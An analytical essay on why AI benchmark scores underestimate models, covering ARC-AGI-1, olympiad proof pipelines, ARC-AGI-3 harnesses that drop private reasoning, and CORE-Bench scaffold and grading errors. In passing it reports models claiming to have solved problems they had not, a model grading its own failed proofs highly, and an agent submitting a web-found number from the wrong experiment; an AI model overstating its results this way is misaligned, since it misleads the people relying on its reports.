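By 2026 the best models had practically solved the benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed identical scores of 98.5% for GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4, so ARC-AGI-1 no longer distinguishes the leading models.

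Some recent models have also been trained on ARC puzzles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 says the company trained the model on puzzles from both public sets. The reported scores came from semi-private puzzles that were not in the training data, so the model could not simply have copied the answers. But Chollet meant to test how well a system copes with something it could not prepare for, and training on hundreds of ARC puzzles at least prepares a model for the format.

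## Olympiad proofs: a weak result and a pipeline that checks its own work

In July 2025, researchers tested language models on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship of school mathematics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the models then available, with less than a third of the marks. The same month, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved five of the six problems when they had it check and repair its own proofs. Olympiad problems have no equivalent of the puzzle examples on which Greenblatt could test his ARC programs, so it is harder to tell how much of the improvement was real.

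### Proofs and final answers

Many mathematics benchmarks, including the very difficult FrontierMath, mark only the final answer. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) gives an example of what this misses. One problem asks for every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 tried linear functions, found g(x) = 5x, and gave it as the only solution. The answer is correct, but o3 had not ruled out nonlinear functions, so it would get few points or none in a proof competition.

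### The USA Mathematical Olympiad

MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on new competitions before the problems can get into training data. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and asked for complete proofs. Each model wrote four proofs per problem, and its score on a problem was the average of all four. Four judges with olympiad experience marked the proofs, two to each problem. Each problem was worth up to 7 points, for a maximum total of 42.

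A May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 12.6 points, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.3, o3 with 9.1 and o4-mini with 8.0. None of the other seven models averaged more than 2.0, and only one of their 168 proofs earned full marks. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem.

Petrov and colleagues also had models grade the proofs, giving them the marking scheme and a correct solution. One grader, o3-mini, gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, while the human judges gave them 0.9. That was a bad sign for any method that relies on a model to check its own work.

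### The IMO: the best of 32 proofs

MathArena's IMO test gave models a better chance. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem, then chose one by comparing them in pairs in a knockout tournament (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, *MathArena*, 2025). Human judges marked only the winning proof. The published scores are averages over four runs.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3 points out of 42, short of the 19 needed for a bronze medal. It averaged 5.0 on Problem 3, 4.0 on Problem 5, 3.3 on Problem 4 and 1.0 on Problem 1, and scored 0 on the other two. GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the competition, scored 16.0.

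One judge looked at some of the unselected proofs and estimated that without tournament selection, scores would have been below 10%, or about 4 points. So the score of 13.3 already includes much of the benefit of repeated attempts.

But a tournament among 32 drafts can't fix a gap that they all share. Epoch AI's *We Didn't Learn Much from the IMO* notes that Gemini solved one medium-difficulty problem in at least one run and came close on two easier ones. MathArena thought models could improve significantly by correcting such relatively minor logical faults.

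### Huang and Yang's pipeline

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, added a way to fix them. Gemini does every step, without web search or other tools:

1. It drafts a proof. The prompt puts rigour ahead of the final answer and asks for partial results if the model can't find a complete solution.
2. It reviews the draft and tries to improve it.
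3. It receives a new prompt telling it to act as an IMO grader and list every fault without fixing any. The prompt distinguishes critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the reasoning is incomplete.
4. Optionally, it goes through the list and removes mistaken complaints.
5. It repairs the proof, which then returns to step 3.

The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes the check five times, and ends the attempt if serious faults persist. Huang and Yang ran the whole pipeline repeatedly until they had a solution.

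The extra steps also let Gemini reason for longer. It could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, and Huang and Yang found that it nearly always used them all on the first draft. Each later request let it use up to 32,768 more.

With this pipeline, Gemini solved Problems 1 to 5. Its proof for Problem 6 relied on a false claim about how tiles could lie on a grid. In an October version of the paper, Huang and Yang reported that Grok 4 and GPT-5 had solved the same five problems with the pipeline.

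### Hints, graders and computing power

For the July result, Huang and Yang had told Gemini to try induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. These are standard techniques, but choosing the right one is part of solving a problem. Apart from Problem 6, Gemini had done worst on these two problems in MathArena's test. Huang and Yang later removed only the hints, and Gemini still solved both problems, using more computation. Even without those two problems, full marks on the other three would make 21 points, enough for a bronze medal.

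The grading is a bigger weakness, because Huang and Yang name no outside grader for their IMO proofs. MathArena had two judges mark each proof, and IMO coordinators marked the solutions by Gemini Deep Think, a more advanced system that scored 35 points according to Google DeepMind (2025). Huang and Yang did publish their proofs in full, so any mathematician can check them.

The pipeline probably also used far more computing power. MathArena spent about $108 on each Gemini run, or $18 per problem. Huang and Yang don't report a total cost, but *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the pipeline costs about $372 per problem with 100 runs. The paper's upper limit is $1,920 per problem, for 100 runs of 30 rounds, with two requests of 32,000 tokens per round. The IMO solutions may have needed fewer runs. Without a comparison at equal cost, we can't tell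 how much of the improvement came from the repairs rather than the additional computing.

### Independent tests of the pipeline

Two other groups of graders have marked the pipeline's proofs on other problems. MathArena ran Huang and Yang's public code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students (IMC), which took place after they had released it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later MathArena paper, says that experts from the team wrote the marking schemes and graded the solutions. At Google DeepMind, Luong and colleagues tested the pipeline on their own benchmark, IMO-ProofBench, with up to 100 runs per problem and human experts as graders. These are Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores:

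| Problems | Without the pipeline | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| IMC 2025 | 57.7% | 94.5% |
| IMO-ProofBench, basic (30 problems) | 55.2% | 69.5% |
| IMO-ProofBench, advanced (30 problems) | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| – USAMO 2025 (6 of the advanced problems) | 33.3% | 52.4% |
| – altered IMO 2024 (6) | 7.1% | 19.1% |
| – newly written (18) | 15.9% | 17.5% |

The IMC result is the best evidence that earlier tests had underestimated Gemini. The same model attempted the same new problems with and without the pipeline, and the graders had not built the pipeline. With it, Gemini would have ranked third among 434 human participants, compared with 92nd without it.

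The pipeline helped much less on the advanced problems. On the 18 new ones, it added about two marks out of 126. The gain was larger on the USAMO problems, but those problems were already public, and Luong and colleagues suspect that some systems were overfitted to them. Google DeepMind was also promoting Gemini Deep Think, which scored 65.7% on the advanced set, but this gave it no obvious reason to understate the difference between two ways of running Gemini 2.5 Pro.

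The 17.5% score on new olympiad-style problems is hard to reconcile with five out of six at the IMO. The IMO problems may have suited Gemini better, since it had solved or nearly solved three of them without the pipeline. Outside graders might also have been stricter than Huang and Yang. The IMO score of 13.3 therefore probably underestimated what Gemini could do with more elaborate elicitation, but it is uncertain by how much.

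### Checking without an answer key

Dang and colleagues report that, for 28 of the 30 advanced problems, the pipeline returned a proof that had passed all five of its internal checks. If all those proofs had been right, the pipeline would have scored at least 93%, but the experts gave it 24.8%.

The main difference from Greenblatt's method is how reliable the check is. A program that produces the wrong grid on a known ARC example fails every time, however sensible its code looks. But a model checking a proof may share the misconception that led to the error. Repairs can then make matters worse, because they remove only the faults the model can detect. Dang and colleagues use the term "cognitive well" for cases where the proof settles into a wrong form that both the solver and the checker accept.

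Dang and colleagues traced one wrong acceptance to the prompts. Gemini had stated that its solution was incomplete, as instructed in the first prompt, and had given proofs of two partial results. The checker seemed to verify only those partial results. When they ran the checker 20 more times on the same text, it accepted the solution six times. After they deleted the statement that the solution was incomplete, it rejected the text all 20 times.

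At that acceptance rate, a bad proof would pass five independent checks with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. But if each of 100 runs produced a bad proof and put it through the five checks once, at least one would be accepted with probability 1 − (1 − 0.3^5)^100, or about 22%. When the checker is unreliable, extra attempts also give wrong proofs more chances to be accepted.

The pipeline may accept wrong proofs less often when it is run fewer times. When Dang and colleagues ran it once on the advanced problems, it produced 14 correct solutions and one wrong one, and left 15 problems unfinished. But an automatic grader marked these solutions, and it misses some errors that human experts catch.

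Dang and colleagues then built a pipeline designed to escape the well. It takes unproven claims from a stalled proof and asks fresh copies of the model, which can't see the original proof, to try to prove each claim and its opposite. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert graders gave it more than twice the score of Huang and Yang's pipeline on the advanced problems, and it cost roughly a tenth as much. So even 24.8% was well below what Gemini 2.5 Pro could achieve.

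### Mathematics in 2026

All of these scores are now badly out of date. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that by May 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 98% on the new USAMO and 74% on research-level questions taken from recent papers. Olympiad problems are no longer a serious test for the best models. MathArena warns that its own tests have sometimes understated what models can do, and it tries to reproduce companies' reported scores before publishing lower ones.

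Models have become better at grading proofs, too. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4's marks for three models, including itself, were within one percentage point of the final human-reviewed scores. In May, most models still had trouble recognising that a statement can't be proved. When MathArena asked them to prove false statements based on recent papers, GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof in 72% of cases, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 16%.

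## ARC-AGI-3: what happened when models could keep their reasoning

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games. OpenAI then found that the test software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. With that reasoning kept and the older history summarised, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

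### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026 as a successor to the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. It consists of games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to teach the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned. ARC Prize's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 private ones for a competition.

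ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the leading AI models. The human score means that people can solve every game, not that a typical person would score 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

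The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. If the median player who completed a level used h actions and the model used a, then

level score = (h/a)²,

with a cap that allows a small bonus for beating the human number. A model that takes 60 actions where a person takes 20 gets 11% for that level. ARC Prize stops a run when the model has used five times the human number. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last has 5/15.

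These rules make low scores hard to interpret. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, using four times as many actions as a person, would score 1/16 × 1/15, or about 0.4%. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The commenter momom2 objected in *momom2's shortform* that squaring penalizes below-human play for no good reason and makes the score most informative close to human level.

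The score is 0.50% in the paper but 0.26% in the announcement, probably because the scoring changed in between. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the human baseline changed in April from the second-best player on each level to the median player, which makes it easier to score well.

### What the model could no longer see

A reasoning model writes private reasoning before each visible reply. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI keeps that reasoning in the conversation and, when the conversation gets too long, replaces the older part with a summary, a process it calls compaction. OpenAI trains its models to work this way.

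The official ARC-AGI-3 harness kept the grids, the moves and the model's visible replies, but dropped the model's private reasoning after each action. The prompt printed in the paper included the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn" but no warning that the private reasoning would be dropped.

Here is how that might look in an invented game, in which the player has to turn a notched block to match an outline and then slide it into place:

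| Turn | Private reasoning | Visible reply | Gone by the next turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The block may be movable and the outline may be the goal. Try keys 1, 2 and 3 in that order. | "Testing key 1." | The guess about the goal, and the plan for keys 2 and 3 |
| 2 | Key 1 turned the block. The notch has to point down, like the outline's. Two more turns. | "Key 1 turns the block." | The reason for turning the block, and how many turns remain |
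| 3 | What is the block for? The outline has the same notch, pointing down. One more turn. | "Turning again." | The same conclusion, which the model has now reached twice |
| 50 | Level 2 has a new block. What does key 1 do? | "Testing key 1." | The first grids and the note from turn 2, as well as the latest reasoning |

The last row shows a second problem. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages. One grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 grids fit. By the end of a 200-move run, the model would see roughly the last fifth of it. If it had not pressed key 1 recently, it would have to test the key again to learn what it does, and each test counts as an action. Because the score is squared, a model that needs twice as many actions gets a quarter of the score.

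A model could make up for losing its reasoning by copying everything important into each reply. GPT-5.6 Sol left only brief notes, which is unsurprising since it normally keeps its reasoning.

### From 13.3% to 38.3%

OpenAI rebuilt the harness with its newer programming interface, the Responses API, and turned on retained reasoning and compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol spent less time on each move because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens in total. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

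The model and the 25 public games were the same, so 13.3% was an underestimate. OpenAI describes improvements from each of the two settings but doesn't give separate scores for them. The tripling may be less dramatic than it sounds, because a model's score nearly triples if it completes the same levels with 1.7 times fewer actions. Efficiency wasn't the whole explanation, since the model also solved later levels in that one game that it hadn't solved before, but OpenAI doesn't say how many more levels it completed overall.

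The official 7.8% comes from the semi-private games and the 38.3% from the public ones, so the two scores aren't a valid before-and-after comparison. The Decoder compared them, and also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Claude Opus 5, which officially scored 30.2%. That second comparison also mixes public and semi-private games, as well as two different test setups.

It is unclear whether the public or the semi-private games are easier. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as materially easier for both people and AI. ARC Prize states in its more recent *Official Testing Policy* that the public games are harder and that scores on the semi-private ones should be higher. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the paper's description better. The order may differ from model to model, since the sets contain different kinds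 of games. Either way, nobody can work out from the 38.3% what GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored on the semi-private set. The 7.8% was very likely too low as well, but I would want a rerun on those games before estimating by how much.

OpenAI had an interest in the result. Five days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5, which quadrupled the record on the benchmark, and OpenAI's article ends by recommending its own API. But the games are public and any customer can use the settings, so other testers can check the comparison. OpenAI also says it had previously traced a surprisingly low public score to a harness that dropped reasoning.

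### How people had explained the low scores

Before OpenAI described the fault, the low scores seemed to reflect the models' abilities. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the 7.8% score scandalous and described the benchmark as testing a kind of intelligence that AI struggles with.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. It found that the models noticed what a key did without working out the rule behind it, mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, and finished a level without learning anything they could use on the next.

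GPT-5.5 often named the right idea but never committed to it. In one game, it considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi as possible explanations. ARC Prize concluded that the model had difficulty compressing its observations into a theory, but a harness that deleted each theory after one move could produce the same behaviour. OpenAI did not publish a rerun of GPT-5.5, so it is impossible to say how much of the failure was due to the model.

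Claude Opus 4.7 had the opposite problem. It settled on a wrong theory and stuck to it, which forgetting doesn't explain very well. In one game, it finished the first level in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did, then carried the mistake into the second level and never recovered.

### The case for one minimal interface

ARC Prize kept the harness simple, with the same prompt for every model and no tools, because this makes differences in score easier to attribute to the models. The foundation also wants to know how a system handles a problem that nobody has prepared it for, and it argues that a future general intelligence should not need a custom-built program around it. In the extreme case, scores from such programs can be meaningless. ARC Prize released one that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

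ARC Prize's main experimental evidence is weaker than it first appears. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University let the model search its own history with Python code. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. ARC Prize took this as clear evidence that gains on seen games don't carry over to unseen ones. But neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness carried over to some new games and not to others.

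The AI company Symbolica saw a similar pattern with a different harness, in which a coordinating agent delegates to helpers that return short summaries. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 36.08% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.6, for $1,005. The system completed 113 of 182 levels and seven of the 25 games. It scored 69% on TR87 but 0.2% on BP35, so BP35 may just be hard.

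Symbolica's score is unverified. The company compared it with a score of roughly 0.25% for the same model without the harness, which was apparently an official score from the semi-private games. Symbolica's harness had also solved the three early public games before launch, but there is little sign that it was tuned to them, since it averaged 34% on those three, slightly below its overall score.

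A harness that isn't fitted to particular games can still contain knowledge about the benchmark's format. In the Hacker News discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, the commenter lairv passed on a statement from the harness's makers that it was not specific to ARC-AGI. François Chollet replied that the harness was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and pointed to its prompts.

Chollet relied on the same objection after OpenAI's article, when he distinguished settings open to every customer from harnesses made for the benchmark. He acknowledged that letting companies use different settings could create a "parity issue", but he was willing to accept that. He also said that ARC Prize had already discussed compaction with OpenAI at length.

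This is a sensible line, and OpenAI's settings are allowed under it because neither contains any information about the games. They also make the test more like the one people took. The human testers had no notebook or code interpreter, but they could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier.

A purpose-built harness can raise scores much further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against earlier play, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the same public games where OpenAI had reported 38.3%. The researchers used a higher reasoning effort to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raises the figure somewhat, and ARC Prize has not verified it. Under Chollet's rule, the score is little evidence of how GPT-5.6 Sol handles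 unfamiliar problems by itself, but it suggests that 38.3% was still far below what the model could be made to achieve.

### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize changed its policy and published results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran both on the semi-private games:

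| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

This is better evidence than OpenAI's experiment because the benchmark's own organisers ran the same model on the same games under both conditions. The usual comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, takes the best score from each column and mixes two effort settings. The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column probably mean nothing. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort setting. At maximum effort, its run cost about $17,300, compared with $26,100 in the Standard harness.

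Astra's score depended heavily on how much it reasoned in the Standard harness, but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter. Oddly, in the Standard harness it scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but without private reasoning, the model may have done more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness kept.

Astra also took good notes, using a compact shorthand it invented for the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the steps still to come. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded the turn, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. This probably helped Astra reach 62.7% under conditions in which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. The Standard harness therefore tests both whether a model can play the games and whether it can choose what to write down for later. Note-taking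 is a useful skill, but a low score doesn't show whether a model lacked that skill or the ability to play.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and are much simpler than the real world.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the 99.9% score, which many reports compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the two scores come from different harnesses and that The Next Web, which published the article, had made the same comparison. In the Standard harness, the improvement was still very large, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

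Constantin also reports that OpenAI revised five published metrics after the launch. The ARC-AGI-3 score seems unchanged, since ARC Prize still listed 99.95% for GPT-6 in November. But its results page gives one figure per model without naming the harness, so Astra's Provider Adapter score appears in the same column as GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.78%.

The choice of harness can now change which model ranks first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter, which lets models keep their reasoning, and 70.3% in the Standard harness, where they have to rely on their notes. Claude Fable 5.2 led in the Standard harness with 81.2%. ARC Prize's results page lists it at 97.72%, presumably with the Provider Adapter, which would put it behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the Provider Adapter and 49.8% in the Standard harness. The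 three models are within three points of each other with the Provider Adapter and spread across more than 30 points in the Standard harness.

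## CORE-Bench: an agent scaffold that held back a newer model

In late November 2025, researchers at Princeton University reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. About a week later, they reported 78% for the same model in a different scaffold, and 95% after correcting the grading. The testers replaced the whole scaffold, whereas on ARC-AGI-3 two settings had made the difference. The effect of changing the scaffold varied greatly from one model to another.

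### Reproducing a paper from its code

Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built CORE-Bench from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science, after checking that each paper's code still ran. Half of the papers form the test set, so CORE-Bench Hard has 45 test tasks. The agent gets a paper's code and data, along with a README file that briefly introduces the code. It has to install the required software libraries, work out which command to run, and answer questions about the output, such as a neural network's accuracy after the tenth round of training. A task counts as solved only if every answer is right.

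Installing the libraries is often the hardest part, because research code tends to need old versions. In one task, GPT-4o installed version 0.14.4 of a library when the code needed version 0.6. It inferred that the code probably needed an older version but reached its spending limit before identifying which one.

GPT-4o solved 7% of the Hard tasks when run in AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold. Siegel and colleagues then adapted AutoGPT to the benchmark as CORE-Agent. They added a program that checked the format of the answer file, and hints based on mistakes the agent had made on the training papers. The hints included installing all the necessary libraries before running anything, and converting notebook output into a PDF or an image before reading it. GPT-4o's score rose to 21%. Siegel and colleagues guessed that stronger models would need fewer such adaptations.

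### One scaffold for every model

CORE-Agent later became the standard scaffold for CORE-Bench on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier testers had run four or more of its nine chosen models in the same scaffold on only two of its nine chosen benchmarks, which made it hard to compare the models fairly. On CORE-Bench, the team therefore ran every model in CORE-Agent and also in a "generalist" scaffold without instructions for any particular benchmark. The first round of HAL tests cost about $40,000, and the team could afford only one run for most combinations.

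This plan assumed that one scaffold would suit all models about equally well. HAL's own results already gave some reason to doubt this. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better in one scaffold and OpenAI's models in another. On CORE-Bench, Kapoor and colleagues found obstacles in the test environment, such as a library that would not install, in 40% of failed attempts and 11% of successful ones.

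### From 19 tasks to 42

Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench in Claude Code, the company's scaffold for programming. He sent the results to the HAL team, along with several grading errors he had found. The team spent three days checking them. Sayash Kapoor announced the outcome on 3 December in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

HAL's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives the scores to two decimal places, which is enough to work out the number of tasks behind the first two. The third follows from the two failures that Kapoor says remained:

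| Conditions | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 19 of 45 | 42.2% |
| Claude Code | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
| Claude Code, corrected grading | 42 of 44 | 95.5% |

Kapoor says that the team marked eight tasks as correct after reading Claude's answers and removed one task from the benchmark. These numbers don't seem to add up. Claude had failed ten tasks in Claude Code. If eight of those became successes and the removed task was a ninth, one failure would be left, for a score of 43 of 44, or 97.7%.

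The figures fit if Claude had originally passed the removed task, since 35 − 1 + 8 = 42. That would be strange, because the team removed the task for relying on data that was no longer online, but it is possible, since a later review found that an agent could get the answers to 20 of the 45 tasks from files that were already there. If Claude had failed the removed task, the team must have turned seven failures into successes, not eight. The one-task discrepancy hardly affects the result.

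The change of scaffold therefore added 16 tasks to the score, and regrading added a net seven. The scaffold change meets the strict definition of an underestimate because the model, the tasks and the automatic grader stayed the same. Each score comes from one run, but a difference of 16 tasks out of 45 is too large to plausibly be chance. Claude Code was also cheaper, at $87 for the whole benchmark compared with $169.

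The jump from 42% to 95% is less informative because the leaderboard gives a corrected score only for the Claude Code run, and some of the same grading errors may have lowered CORE-Agent's score too. If all eight regraded tasks had also become successes for CORE-Agent, it would have scored at most 27 of 44, or 61%.

### Right answers marked wrong

Some of the grading errors came from a rule that was meant to be lenient. Some research code gives a slightly different result each time, so Siegel and colleagues had run every paper's code three times and accepted any number within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall:

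interval = mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation of their results, and t is a statistical constant, about 4.3 for three runs. If the three runs give 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, then s is 0.01 and the grader accepts anything from about 0.77 to 0.87.

If all three runs give 0.8234568, however, s is zero and the interval shrinks to that one number. An agent that reports 0.8234567 then fails, although calculations on different computers can easily differ in the last digit. For numerical answers, s was usually zero, since only 17 of the benchmark's 181 questions had answers that varied between runs.

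Other questions had more than one reasonable answer. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a fuller review of the benchmark. One question asked for a p-value when the code produced three. Another asked for the colour of a line that appeared in different colours in two plots. A third asked for an accuracy that the code wrote in full to a text file and rounded in a figure. The answer key contained the rounded value, so an agent that copied the full value got no credit.

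Removing the task with the dead download link was straightforward, because no agent could reproduce the paper without the data. Nadgir and colleagues also found a less obvious problem in another task. Its three original runs had agreed, but after several agents failed without any visible mistake, the researchers ran the code twice more and found that its answer could change. Three identical results could therefore make the grader too strict.

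The review found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20, four of which also had errors. In one task with a shortcut, the agent had to name the blue line in a plot, and could guess the answer because the plotting software always assigns colours in the same order. Claude may therefore have achieved some of its 42 successes without reproducing the paper. Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added ten to make a 39-task version called CORE-Bench v1.1.

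### Why nobody noticed earlier

A faulty answer key can lower an agent's score only when the agent produces a right answer. The agents of 2024 mostly didn't produce one, because they got stuck installing libraries or picked the wrong output file.

Faulty grading is harder to notice when an agent fails most tasks. If eight tasks have faulty grading and the faults are spread evenly, an agent able to solve one task in five will lose only one or two tasks to them, among more than 35 failures. Someone who reads a few of the failed attempts will probably see only the agent's own mistakes. For Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, bad grading accounted for at least seven of ten failures, so most of the failures Carlini could have looked at would have revealed a problem.

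Stronger agents also find solutions that the benchmark's designers did not expect. Kapoor writes that Opus 4.5 often used a correct method that differed slightly from the one the team had in mind, and that the automatic grader rejected the result. He concludes that automatic grading works for roughly the first 80% of a benchmark and people must check the rest by hand.

### A scaffold that suited some models better than others

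Carlini had also run three older Claude models in Claude Code. HAL had tested all four in CORE-Agent, with and without a setting for more reasoning. These are the numbers of tasks solved out of 45, before any regrading:

| Model (2025 release) | CORE-Agent | CORE-Agent, high reasoning | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 (May) | 13 | 15 | 21 |
| Opus 4.1 (August) | 23 | 19 | 19 |
| Sonnet 4.5 (September) | 17 | 20 | 28 |
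| Opus 4.5 (November) | 19 | 19 | 35 |

Opus 4.1 appeared to be the best of the four models in CORE-Agent, but it was the worst in Claude Code, where its successor solved nearly twice as many tasks. Anyone who compared the two Opus models using CORE-Agent, the standard scaffold, would have concluded that the newer one was worse at this kind of work.

Opus 4.1 is the only model that did better in CORE-Agent, but the evidence for that is weak. It solved four more tasks there in single runs, and this lead disappeared with high reasoning. The gains for Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 are also modest, at six and eight tasks over their better CORE-Agent runs. Only the gain for Opus 4.5 is too large to reasonably attribute to chance.

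### Two hypotheses

Kapoor offers two possible explanations but doesn't choose between them. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have started to hinder stronger ones.

The second idea fits the guess that Siegel and colleagues made in 2024, but the result from HAL's generalist scaffold is evidence against it. That scaffold has no CORE-Bench instructions, yet the model scored only 33% with it, according to HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. So removing the hints was not enough. The two scaffolds use the same software library, so they may share some other weakness.

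The results on CORE-Bench v1.1 make both explanations look less convincing. Nadgir and colleagues ran three models in CORE-Agent, in the open-source scaffold OpenCode, and in the developer's own scaffold, which is Claude Code for the Claude models and Codex for GPT-5.4. The table shows tasks solved out of 39:

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 32 | 35 |
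| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 32 | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 33 | 37 |

Opus 4.5 was now only three tasks behind in CORE-Agent, and the newer Opus 4.6 got a perfect score there. If CORE-Agent's instructions held back every strong model, they should have lowered Opus 4.6's score too. Opus 4.6 should also have done better in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent if Anthropic's tuning gave its models a large advantage in Claude Code.

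The comparison isn't entirely fair, because CORE-Agent could spend five hours on each task and the other scaffolds only 45 minutes. Five of the seven failures in Claude Code were timeouts. Reasoning settings also varied. It is unclear how much of Opus 4.5's improvement with CORE-Agent came from the revised tasks and grading and how much from the test conditions.

GPT-5.4 did badly in CORE-Agent, and the logs show some of the reasons. In one task, the links to the paper's data pointed to a folder that didn't exist, so the input folder looked empty. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the published result and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 ran into a similar fault in the same scaffold, but it replaced the broken links and solved the task. GPT-5.4 also solved the task when it ran in Codex.

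CORE-Agent also seems to make models more likely to read answers off images. Opus 4.5 did this in 62% of its CORE-Agent runs and 3% of its Claude Code runs. The method succeeded 93% of the time when the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on running the original code. The difference between the scaffolds gives the second hypothesis some support, since the original hints told models how to extract results from images. But something about the individual model must matter too, because Opus 4.6 solved everything.

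### The developers' interest

Kapoor's first hypothesis has commercial consequences. A company can train its model to work with its own scaffold, while an outside developer has to adapt to each new model after its release. If this makes a large difference, customers will find it harder to switch to another company's model, and independent scaffolds will become less competitive. Anthropic benefits from a result showing that its model does best in its own product, although the HAL team checked these runs.

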